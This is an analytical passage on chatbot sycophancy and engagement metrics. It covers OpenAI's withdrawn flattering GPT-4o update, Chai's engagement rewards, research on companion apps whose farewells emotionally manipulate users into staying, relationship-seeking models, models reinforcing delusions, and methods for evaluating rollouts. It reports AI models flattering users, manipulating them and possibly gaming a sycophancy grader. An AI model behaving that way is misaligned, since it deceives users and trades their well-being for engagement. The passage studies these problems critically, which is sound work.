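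The problem may have begun even before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI released GG on March 27, so unless all of those emails arrived in the last few days of the month, some concerned an earlier version.

OpenAI's A/B test compared HH with GG, the model it would replace. Even with a larger sample and a measure of sycophancy in both arms, the difference between them would have shown how much sycophancy HH added, not whether GG already flattered too much. Small increases in flattery can add up across updates, just as small losses in retention can. To notice this buildup of flattery, a company needs a fixed standard for acceptable replies or an older model to compare with.

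### How a release rule would have judged HH

According to the employees, approval and early retention both rose with HH. HH would therefore have passed a rule that flags higher approval combined with lower retention. It would also have passed a release rule like Spotify's, with preferred answers as the success metric and daily return as the guardrail. In the table of four patterns, HH belongs in the row where both outcomes improve.

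A larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in releasing HH, but the company later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. To detect it, graders could have read a random sample of replies from each arm and counted unwarranted praise, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 a few months later. A measure of task success might also have helped, though it would have missed some of the replies that worried OpenAI most, which validated users' doubts, fueled their anger or encouraged impulsive decisions.

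Expert testers raised concerns before the release, and the public complained afterward. The case is stronger evidence for investigating conflicts between testers and metrics before release than for trusting testers over metrics. People know about these testers because they turned out to be right. It is unknown how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that then caused no trouble, and a company that blocked every model that worried its testers would also lose some good ones. Here the testers had already described the behavior that worried them, so OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days and measured how often it occurred.

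The case also provides little evidence about whether flattery drives users away in the long run. OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days, before it could measure any delayed loss of users. It attributed the problem to its focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that approval would have fallen with time, but nobody observed this for HH.

### Why test users and the public seemed to differ

The simplest explanation is that most users in both groups liked HH and a small minority hated it. The *Times* describes the critics as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. One posted complaint per 10,000 users would have produced 50,000 complaints. In a test arm of 100,000 people, the same rate would produce only ten, too few to affect an average.

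People also consistently preferred sycophantic models in experiments led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky with 2,405 participants, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Even a single sycophantic conversation made participants up to 28% less willing to apologize or repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that participants rated a more sycophantic assistant slightly worse on decision tasks, so the preference may depend on whether people want a correct answer or support in a quarrel.

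A second possibility is that people tired of the compliments as they read more replies. In support of this, OpenAI wrote in its first post that it did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. But the complaints began almost immediately, so if people did tire of the compliments, at least the heavy users must have done so quickly.

Publicity probably increased the number of complaints too, by prompting people to look for absurd praise. Willison quotes a reply in which the model called part of someone's plan to sell poop "pure genius". The person who asked about the soggy cereal cafe was also testing the model. People in an A/B test don't usually know what to look for, and most would ask about their real plans, where they have less reason to suspect the praise.

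The test users may also have had a somewhat different product from the one OpenAI released. OpenAI doesn't say whether they had the same system prompt as the public, or how much information about them was stored in the model's memory. The company has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. If the system prompt or memory differed, the A/B test was a valid experiment on a different product.

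The published evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. OpenAI could learn more from the ratings and return rates of all users from April 25 to 27. If these stayed as high as in the test, the complaints probably came from a minority. If they fell, exposure, publicity or a difference in the product is a more likely explanation. The company could also use the time after the rollback as a post-period and keep comparing the original arms, since the people in HH's arm had used it for longer than everyone else.

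### New checks and a growth target

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including those with personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B test results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. According to Georgetown Law, a staff member said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback.

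In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. So the company could act on its own data without a public outcry. But content flags usually mark prohibited material, and flattery would not necessarily trigger them.

OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), by August the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. In the same post, it wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. HH had reportedly done well on daily return.

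The GPT-5 system card reports the reductions in sycophancy mentioned earlier, 69% and 75% in live traffic. OpenAI calls the measurement preliminary and gives neither confidence intervals nor the underlying rates. A 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%, which would affect users very differently. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the published results, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that grader penalizes, but the card doesn't specify whether it did. The figures also don't show what happened to the users who received franker replies.

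Some users disliked GPT-5's colder tone. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", an internal alarm. The *Times* reports that he told staff the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI had declared another Code Orange that spring to deal with sycophancy.

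OpenAI could meet a 5% target without flattery, by attracting new users or making the product faster. But staff who had to meet it would have found a model like HH tempting, since users in its test reportedly came back more often. ChatGPT missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

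In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The phrase alone doesn't prove that, since GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a question, learns from measured correctness as well as users' preferences. But Altman's example was that OpenAI should top LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

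The *Journal* reports that Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from them. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the earlier increase in daily users a "'wow' bump", which the *Journal* says staff followed on internal dashboards. This increase is weaker evidence of the model's effect than a difference between randomly assigned groups would be, because ChatGPT was growing quickly anyway. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

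### Disclosures in 2026

OpenAI has continued to adjust its models to users' preferences. In January 2026 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasons before answering in two settings, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. Users can judge speed immediately, but they may not notice when an answer is less accurate. OpenAI said it bases such adjustments on experiments that balance speed against quality, but it published no results.

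In March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". These can prompt the user to send another message whether or not the rest of the answer is worth reading. OpenAI didn't explain in the release note how the model came to use these phrases, though any reward for continued conversation would encourage them.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, giving declining traffic as its official reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Journal* report that officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain.

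Outside researchers have since found improvements in newer models, according to an October 2026 *Journal* report summarized in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI reports that newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The outside findings are more persuasive on sycophancy because they concern validation directly and the researchers didn't train the models. OpenAI's figures measure policy compliance, and a reply can comply with a self-harm policy and still flatter the user.

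## Retention and engagement as signals a model can win without helping

Users in OpenAI's test reportedly came back more often to HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days. A rise in retention is therefore hard to interpret without knowing why people return.

If a woman opens the same assistant every evening, the company's log records one active user, whatever her reason for returning. She may return because the assistant is useful, for example because it sorted out her household budget. She may also return out of habit, because she has grown attached to it, or because it tells her each night that her novel is superb. Or she may stay because it has stored two years of notes on her health and family, and she would have to explain everything again to a rival's assistant (economists call this a switching cost).

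An A/B test can show that a new model caused more people to return, but not which of these reasons brought them back. How much people use a model is even more ambiguous, as the bug at Bing showed.

### Chai's tests of engagement rewards

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to keep users talking. The chat model, GPT-J, was small by today's standards. It drafted several replies to each message, normally four, and a second model picked the one to show. Chai didn't retrain GPT-J on users' reactions.

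Chai trained three versions of this second model. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or regenerate it, and the third predicted both events together. The company gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one that had no second model.

| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | 30-day retention |
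|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have remained after 30 days, a gain of 24.7% means about 12.5% remained. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about ±4.5 points, so the combined version's lead over the second one could be due to chance.

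The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention, so a team using conversation length as its proxy metric would have picked the worst of the three at keeping users. One possible reason is that a cliffhanger can prompt another message without making anyone want to come back the next day, while people regenerate replies that are bad, such as one in which a character forgets its own name. But the share of regenerated replies fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so that can't be the whole explanation.

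Explicit approval was a poor guide to engagement on Chai. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. When Chai trained the second model to pick four-star replies, conversations became 1.2% longer, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training it to pick replies with at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%. Engagement also depended on more than the text, since adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

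Irvine and colleagues report no measure of benefit to users, such as whether they felt less lonely or were glad they had spent the time. They argue that a chatbot for casual conversation should be entertaining and that people return to what entertains them. Entertainment is a reasonable standard for a game, but a weaker one for a chatbot that plays a friend or mentor. The paper is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results, so it is better evidence that engagement rewards can work than of how large their effects are.

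### Release decisions as optimization

A company can optimize for retention without training on it. If it tests several versions of a model, releases the one that keeps the most users and builds the next versions from it, traits that bring people back will accumulate even if no one intended them.

A simple model shows how much of the gain might come from something other than usefulness:

effect on retention = H + P

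Here H is helpfulness and P is pull, which covers every other reason to return. Suppose H and P vary independently among the candidates, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's sum averages about 1.64, half of which (0.82) is pull.

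The split between pull and helpfulness depends on how much the candidates vary in each. If the standard deviation of pull is 2 instead of 1, the winner's retention rises by 2.60, of which 2.08 comes from pull and 0.52 from helpfulness. Helpfulness still rises, which is a point in favor of selecting on retention. It would fall only if candidates with more pull tended to be less helpful, with a correlation below −0.5 for these standard deviations. At −0.6, retention rises by 1.88 while helpfulness falls by 0.14.

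A single release decision selects only weakly for pull, but the effect adds up over many updates. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among five candidates carries about 2.3 bits, whereas training can draw on millions of ratings. In the model, if a company has only one candidate and releases it whenever it beats the current version, the average gain is 0.56, of which 0.28 is pull. After twelve such decisions, pull would have risen by about 3.4, if the candidates keep varying as much as before.

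Measurement error weakens selection further. Suppose the candidates' true effects on 28-day retention have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With 154,000 users per arm, picking the best of five gains about 0.07 points, compared with 0.12 if the company could measure retention perfectly. With 10,000 users per arm, the gain is only 0.02 points. In both cases the company would still be selecting for retention, even though few of the differences would be statistically significant.

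Selection also depends on training, because a company can release a flattering model only if training has produced one. With HH, the reward for thumbs-up probably made the model more flattering, and it then did better in the live test. Chai's method applies much stronger selection because it selects at every reply instead of every release.

If release decisions favor models that draw users back, newer models should do this more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had a language model score 100 chat models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user. Claiming emotions or lived experience was one example of this behavior. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Selecting models for retention could produce that trend, but so could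 training on annotators' preferences or a deliberate decision to make assistants friendlier.

A company that has kept the candidate models from its past A/B tests could investigate more directly by giving the winners and losers the same prompts and comparing those of similar accuracy. If the winners regularly praise users more or try harder to keep them from ending conversations, the company's release decisions are selecting for the ability to keep users engaged.

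### Replies that delay a goodbye

A chatbot's pull on a user is easiest to recognize after a goodbye, because the user has just said she is finished. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied this moment in six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye.

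The researchers classified 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as emotionally manipulative. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted that she would miss something if she left. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

De Freitas and colleagues connect the difference to the companies' incentives, since the five apps earn more when people stay. That is plausible, but a chat model could also learn clinging farewells from romantic fiction without being rewarded for them. Chai openly optimized for engagement in 2023 but had the lowest rate of the five, although its models may have changed before the audit.

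The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and got either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. After the plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. The other four tactics also increased use, but by less.

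Curiosity and anger, depending on the tactic, explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

In a later experiment, these tactics also raised people's stated intention to stop using the app. A manipulative farewell could therefore increase messages in a one-week live test but lead more users to quit later. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual departures, but this is one of the few results in which engagement and expected retention clearly move in opposite directions.

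### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Retention is closer to a measure of wanting than of liking. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether chatbots can engage users without helping them. They made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, more or less relationship-seeking by adding an adjustable signal to its internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and asked them to talk with their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

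At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and had come to like the others more. A company that compared the models only at the first session would have overestimated the later advantage almost threefold.

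On measures of wanting, by contrast, people who used relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. At the end they were also 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. They rated these versions no more helpful than the others, and their emotional and social health was no better. Moderate warmth had stronger effects than the maximum, which many people found off-putting. By the researchers' scoring, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level.

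Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting their chatbot more while liking it less. That is close to what chance would produce, because they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, and random changes in both would have put about 25% in each group. The comparison between randomized arms is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person fell into the group that wanted the chatbot more and liked it less (one-sided p = 0.025). Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they would soon lose daily access.

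The study couldn't measure retention because the researchers scheduled the sessions. It shows how a warmer model could keep people coming back even as their enjoyment declined, but not how many would return unprompted.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that examined flattery more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often about things they probably shouldn't do, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

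People rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. Their inclination to take personal problems to it, relative to friends and family, also rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. A company would expect both approval and retention to rise.

But the same people were less satisfied with their real social contact, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This effect is small (d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the other group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication.

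The "sycophantic" chatbot affirmed users' views in general, including views that deserved it. The researchers also removed validating language from the neutral chatbot, which made it more austere than a typical assistant. The difference between two versions of a commercial product would probably be smaller.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found no such preference on decision tasks.

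### Heavy use and a contrary trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. They also showed more signs of compulsive use.

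The link between loneliness and time spent talking to ChatGPT is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone going through a breakup may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop.

The randomized part of the study gives a reason not to treat all extra use as harmful. People assigned the more expressive voice talked longest, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. At a given amount of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. That comparison also doesn't isolate the voice's effect, because the voice affected how long people talked.

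A smaller trial goes against the idea that companion chatbots are especially hard to give up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group (14 of 65) said they had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the game group (40 of 65) said they had kept playing.

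The difference is far too large to be chance, although it is based on people's own reports. It is good evidence that three weeks with a companion chatbot doesn't hook most people who didn't seek one out. People who choose to download such an app may respond differently, as may the few who become strongly attached. Six of the 65 people in the chatbot group were still using it at the follow-up.

### The companies' case for retention

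In the August 2025 post that defended return visits as a sign of usefulness, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The company argues that its goals match its users' because people who get real help will want to subscribe for the long term.

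Retention has strengths as a signal, because coming back takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up, and renewing a subscription costs money. Rival assistants are also easy to try, so a programmer whose assistant writes broken code will probably switch, even if the assistant is charming. For work that people do every day and can check, a lasting rise in retention is decent evidence of usefulness.

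Even if people tend to return to useful assistants, they may also return for other reasons, so a high return rate doesn't show that an assistant is useful. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people were almost three times as likely to continue with word games as with Replika. They may well have got more out of the games, but the return rate alone isn't enough to conclude that the games helped them more.

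How often people return is also the wrong standard for occasional needs. OpenAI gives explaining someone's lab results as one example of a helpful conversation. A clear explanation may leave that person with no reason to return for months. A more anxious or teasing answer might bring them back the next morning.

### Four alternatives

A company could judge models by how satisfied users are some time later, how much of their use they regret, their well-being, or how often a visit succeeds. These measures are all noisier or slower than a count of active users, but they come closer to measuring what users get out of the product.

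In the model of release decisions above, noise is less of a problem than pull. Suppose the company picks the best of five candidates on a measure of helpfulness alone, and the chance error in this measure has a variance of 1, equal to the true variance between candidates. The winner's helpfulness rises by 0.82, as much as if the company had selected on perfectly measured retention, but its pull doesn't rise.

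| Measure | What the company asks or counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed satisfaction | Was the answer still good a week or a month later? | Flattery that the user continues to believe |
| Regretted use | Would the user rather have spent the time differently? | Harm the user hasn't noticed |
| Well-being | Did mood, loneliness or social contact change? | The benefit of ordinary help, such as a spreadsheet formula |
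| Success per visit | Did the user get what she came for? | Conversations with no clear goal |

Measuring satisfaction after a delay removes some of the effect of novelty, such as the warm models' early lead in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But a delay doesn't help if people never discover that the assistant misled them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants still rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful after three weeks.

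Asking users about regret would suit cases like the manipulative farewells, where people kept typing after they had tried to leave. YouTube's surveys served a similar purpose. A company can also look for regretted use in its logs by counting messages sent after a user has said goodbye. Surveys about regret have their own biases, because someone may feel guilty about harmless role-play but not regret spending an hour being told that his brother is entirely to blame for their quarrel.

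Well-being surveys test more directly whether companionship helps people. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact at the start and end of the month. People assigned to talk about emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, although they had liked their chatbot more at first. The emotional group was no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have replaced something better rather than done harm. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the separate group at random.

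These effects are small, but a large company could detect them. By the same sample-size rule, detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 completed surveys per arm, compared with 154,000 users for a half-point change in retention. It is harder to get similar people in each arm to answer, as with other delayed surveys.

Success per visit is the best of the four measures for practical requests. Suppose the average user of the old model makes ten visits a month and gets what she needs in six of them. With the new model, she makes seven visits and again succeeds in six. Visits have fallen by 30%, so a company that blocks releases when engagement falls would reject the new model. But success per visit has risen from 60% to 86%, and failed visits have fallen from four to one.

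Like hearts per message, the success rate can mislead. It can rise because the new model drives away people with hard problems. If users stop bringing difficult requests and each make only five visits, all successful, the success rate is 100% even though they get less done than before. The company should therefore also count successful visits per assigned user, which in this example falls from six to five.

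## Model replacements and staggered rollouts as natural experiments

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. As far as outsiders know, it kept no holdout group for comparison. But a replacement like this affects far more people than an A/B test does, and outsiders can observe some of the results. The two main methods for estimating the replacement's effects are interrupted time series and difference-in-differences, and both rely on assumptions about what would have happened without the new model.

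### Interrupted time series

For an interrupted time series, an analyst needs one outcome, measured regularly before and after a change. She fits a trend to the earlier data, extends it past the change and compares it with what happened:

Y_t = a + b·t + c·A_t + d·A_t·(t − T) + error

Y_t is the outcome on day *t*, T is the day of the change, and A_t is 0 before that day and 1 from then on. The slope before the change is *b*, the immediate jump is *c*, and the change in slope afterward is *d*.

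A before-and-after comparison that ignores an existing trend can show an effect when there is none. Suppose the share of replies with a thumbs-up has been rising by 0.01 percentage points a day. The average for the 60 days after a release will then be 0.6 percentage points higher than the average for the 60 days before, even if the new model changed nothing.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the new model and that nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same time. A chatbot company can seldom be sure of either. If it releases a model in August, students return a few weeks later with different questions, and the slope changes regardless of the model. Consecutive days also resemble each other, so an analyst who treats them as independent will understate the margin of error.

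### Difference-in-differences

A release that reaches some countries or apps before others provides a comparison group. The analyst subtracts the late group's change from the early group's:

effect = (early group after − early group before) − (late group after − late group before)

In a hypothetical example, a company releases a model in one country on March 1 and in a second country five weeks later. The "before" figures cover the four weeks up to March 1, and the "after" figures cover the next four weeks, while the second country still has the old model.

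| Outcome | Early country | Late country | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a thumbs-up | 4.0% → 4.6% (+0.6) | 4.1% → 4.2% (+0.1) | +0.5 points |
| Retention | 61.0% → 60.4% (−0.6) | 60.8% → 61.0% (+0.2) | −0.8 points |

Approval rose and retention fell, which suggests approval-seeking, although a model that solves problems faster could produce the same pattern. Subtracting one country's change from the other's removes any lasting difference between them and any change that affected both equally, such as a new feature released worldwide.

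The main assumption is parallel trends. If Y(0) is the outcome that a group would have had without the new model, then

E[Y(0)_after − Y(0)_before | early] = E[Y(0)_after − Y(0)_before | late]

The two countries may start at different levels, but without the release they would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe how the early country would have changed without the release, because it got the new model.

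The late group must also be unaffected by the release, and the analyst must follow the same kinds of people before and after, which is hard when people can quit. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy (2019)*, a study of a Reddit debating community, combined an interrupted time series with a comparison based on delays in removing comments. It could examine only people who kept posting, and people who had a comment removed left the community somewhat more often than other members. A company can avoid this survivorship bias by fixing the list of users in advance and counting those who leave.

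Analysts can partly check parallel trends with a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for earlier months, when the effect should be zero. If the early country was already losing users faster in January, the March estimate is suspect. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks (2026)* compares each affected website with a weighted mix of other sites. On one website, posts and users seemed to start rising before the intervention, which could mean that people anticipated it or that some other event caused the rise.

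Placebo tests also give a more realistic estimate of the error. The usual formula covers only chance differences between users, so it misses events that affect everyone in a country at once, such as a rival's launch or a long holiday. With 154,000 users behind each of the four retention figures, it gives a standard error of 0.25 points, which makes a fall of 0.8 look highly significant. But if the same calculation in months without a release typically gives results about 0.6 points from zero, a fall of 0.8 is unremarkable. Including more countries would reduce this error, which can't be done by adding users in the same two.

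### When release dates differ

When a new model has several release dates, users who already have it can end up as the comparison group for those who have just got it. In another invented example, country A gets the model at the start of February, B at the start of April, and C in May. Bad advice takes time to drive people away, so the model doesn't affect retention in a country's first month with it, but lowers retention by 0.2 points in the second month and 1.2 in the third. Without the model, retention would be 60% everywhere.

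| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60.0% | 60.0% (new) | 59.8% (new) | 58.8% (new) |
| Country B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% (new) |
| Country C | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

From March to April, retention stays the same in B and falls by 1.0 point in A. An analyst who uses A as the control for B would estimate an effect of 0 − (−1.0) = +1.0 point, so a harmful model would appear to have raised retention. A is a bad control because its own delayed losses are still growing.

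The traditional regression for such data, two-way fixed effects, fits an average level for each country, a shift for each month, and a single effect of having the new model. It mixes bad comparisons with sound ones. With data only for countries A and B, the regression estimates an effect of +0.5 points, but the true average over the four country-months with the new model is −0.35.

The econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed an estimator that leaves the bad comparisons out. For each group *g* that got the model in the same month, and each month *t* from then on, it calculates:

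effect(g, t) = (group g's change from the month before its release to month t) − (the change over the same months in groups that still lack the model in month t)

For A in April, this gives −1.2 − 0 = −1.2, with C as the comparison. For B in April, it gives zero. The analyst can then average the effects by time since release, which would show the harm growing, or average all of them, which gives the correct −0.35. Several other recent estimators also avoid using already exposed groups as controls.

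This approach still assumes parallel trends, and it needs some users who don't yet have the model. Once C gets it in May, nobody is left to compare with, so the analyst can't estimate the harm in A's fourth month. Because a chatbot rollout often takes only days or weeks, even a good estimator will mostly capture early reactions.

### Threats and checks

Five problems are especially likely when a company replaces a chat model:

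| Threat | Check that helps | What the check can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose their model | Compare everyone offered the new model with everyone not yet offered it | Whether the company chose the early groups for reasons related to the outcome |
| Price, limits or routing change too | Find users for whom only one thing changed | Which change mattered, if everyone got all of them together |
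| The company patches the model without announcing it | Use the company's version log, or send the same prompts every day | For outsiders, which users got which version |
| Publicity | Look for effects before the release and in places with little coverage | Publicity that mainly affects people who have the new model |
| Users are angry at losing a familiar model | Look separately at people who joined after the switch | How existing users would have judged the new model without the loss |

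Within days of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI responded to protests by bringing GPT-4o back as an option, according to Lai (2026) in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. From then on, people who used GPT-4o had chosen it, so, like volunteer testers, they were not comparable with everyone else. Grouping users by the model they were offered, rather than the one they used, avoids this problem. If the offer lowered retention by 0.8 points and 70% of the people offered the model used it, the effect on those users is about 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.1 points, provided that the offer affected nobody else.

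Simultaneous changes are harder to deal with. GPT-5 also came with a router that decides which model answers, and many protesters objected to losing the menu they had used to pick a model. If a company gives everyone a new model but raises message limits only for paying users, it can subtract the effect among free users from the effect among paying users to estimate the effect of the limits. This assumes that the model affects both groups equally. When everyone gets every change on the same day, the company can estimate only the combined effect.

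A model can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-5 through its API, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model. They compared their October 2025 results with results on the same 14 opening prompts from shortly after the August launch. In August the model had shown about ten times as much negative behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. An analyst who averaged user reactions from August to October would have combined reactions to very different models. A shorter period reduces this risk but leaves less time for delayed effects to appear.

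Publicity can distort the results from both groups. People still waiting for a new model may read that it is cold and complain in advance, which makes the estimated effect too small. People who already have it may start looking for the faults they have read about, which makes the estimate too large. Subtracting one group's result from the other's removes only the distortion that is equal in both.

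Anger over losing a familiar model is the hardest confound to remove, because existing users lose the old model just as they get the new one. Someone who has spent a year learning how to prompt GPT-4o may resent any successor, including a better one. New users haven't lost a model, so their reactions show more about the new model itself, but they may want different things from an assistant. To learn about existing users, a company would need to retire the old model for everyone and randomly assign each user one of two successors. Both groups would then lose the same model, so that loss couldn't explain a difference between them unless one successor were a better substitute.

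### What people posted when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

GPT-5 appears to have been less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues had another language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. Research assistants rated the strength of overt praise and other sycophancy in each reply. In the ChatGPT interface, the average was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. Each average comes from only 14 conversations, all on difficult subjects. But the difference is in the same direction as in OpenAI's own measurements, so the replacement offers a chance to see how users react when an assistant flatters them less. Researchers outside the company have had to study those reactions mainly through public posts.

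*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied an interrupted time series to 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 75,000 members who discuss romantic AI companions, mostly on ChatGPT. The study used a dictionary of rated words to score how pleasant each day's discussion was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before GPT-5's release, the score was rising by 0.00017 a day. Afterward it fell by 0.00033 a day, and a score for how much control the language expressed also turned downward. At those rates, the pleasantness score would be about 0.03 below its old trend sixty days after the release.

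Neither score jumped much at the release, although discussion of model changes increased immediately (d = 0.85). Lee and colleagues take that increase as a sign that GPT-5 probably caused the slower changes too. The increase shows that members noticed the update, but later events could also have caused a gradual decline. The most negative topic in the data was ChatGPT automatically rerouting people to safety models, and any such change in the following months would also affect the trend.

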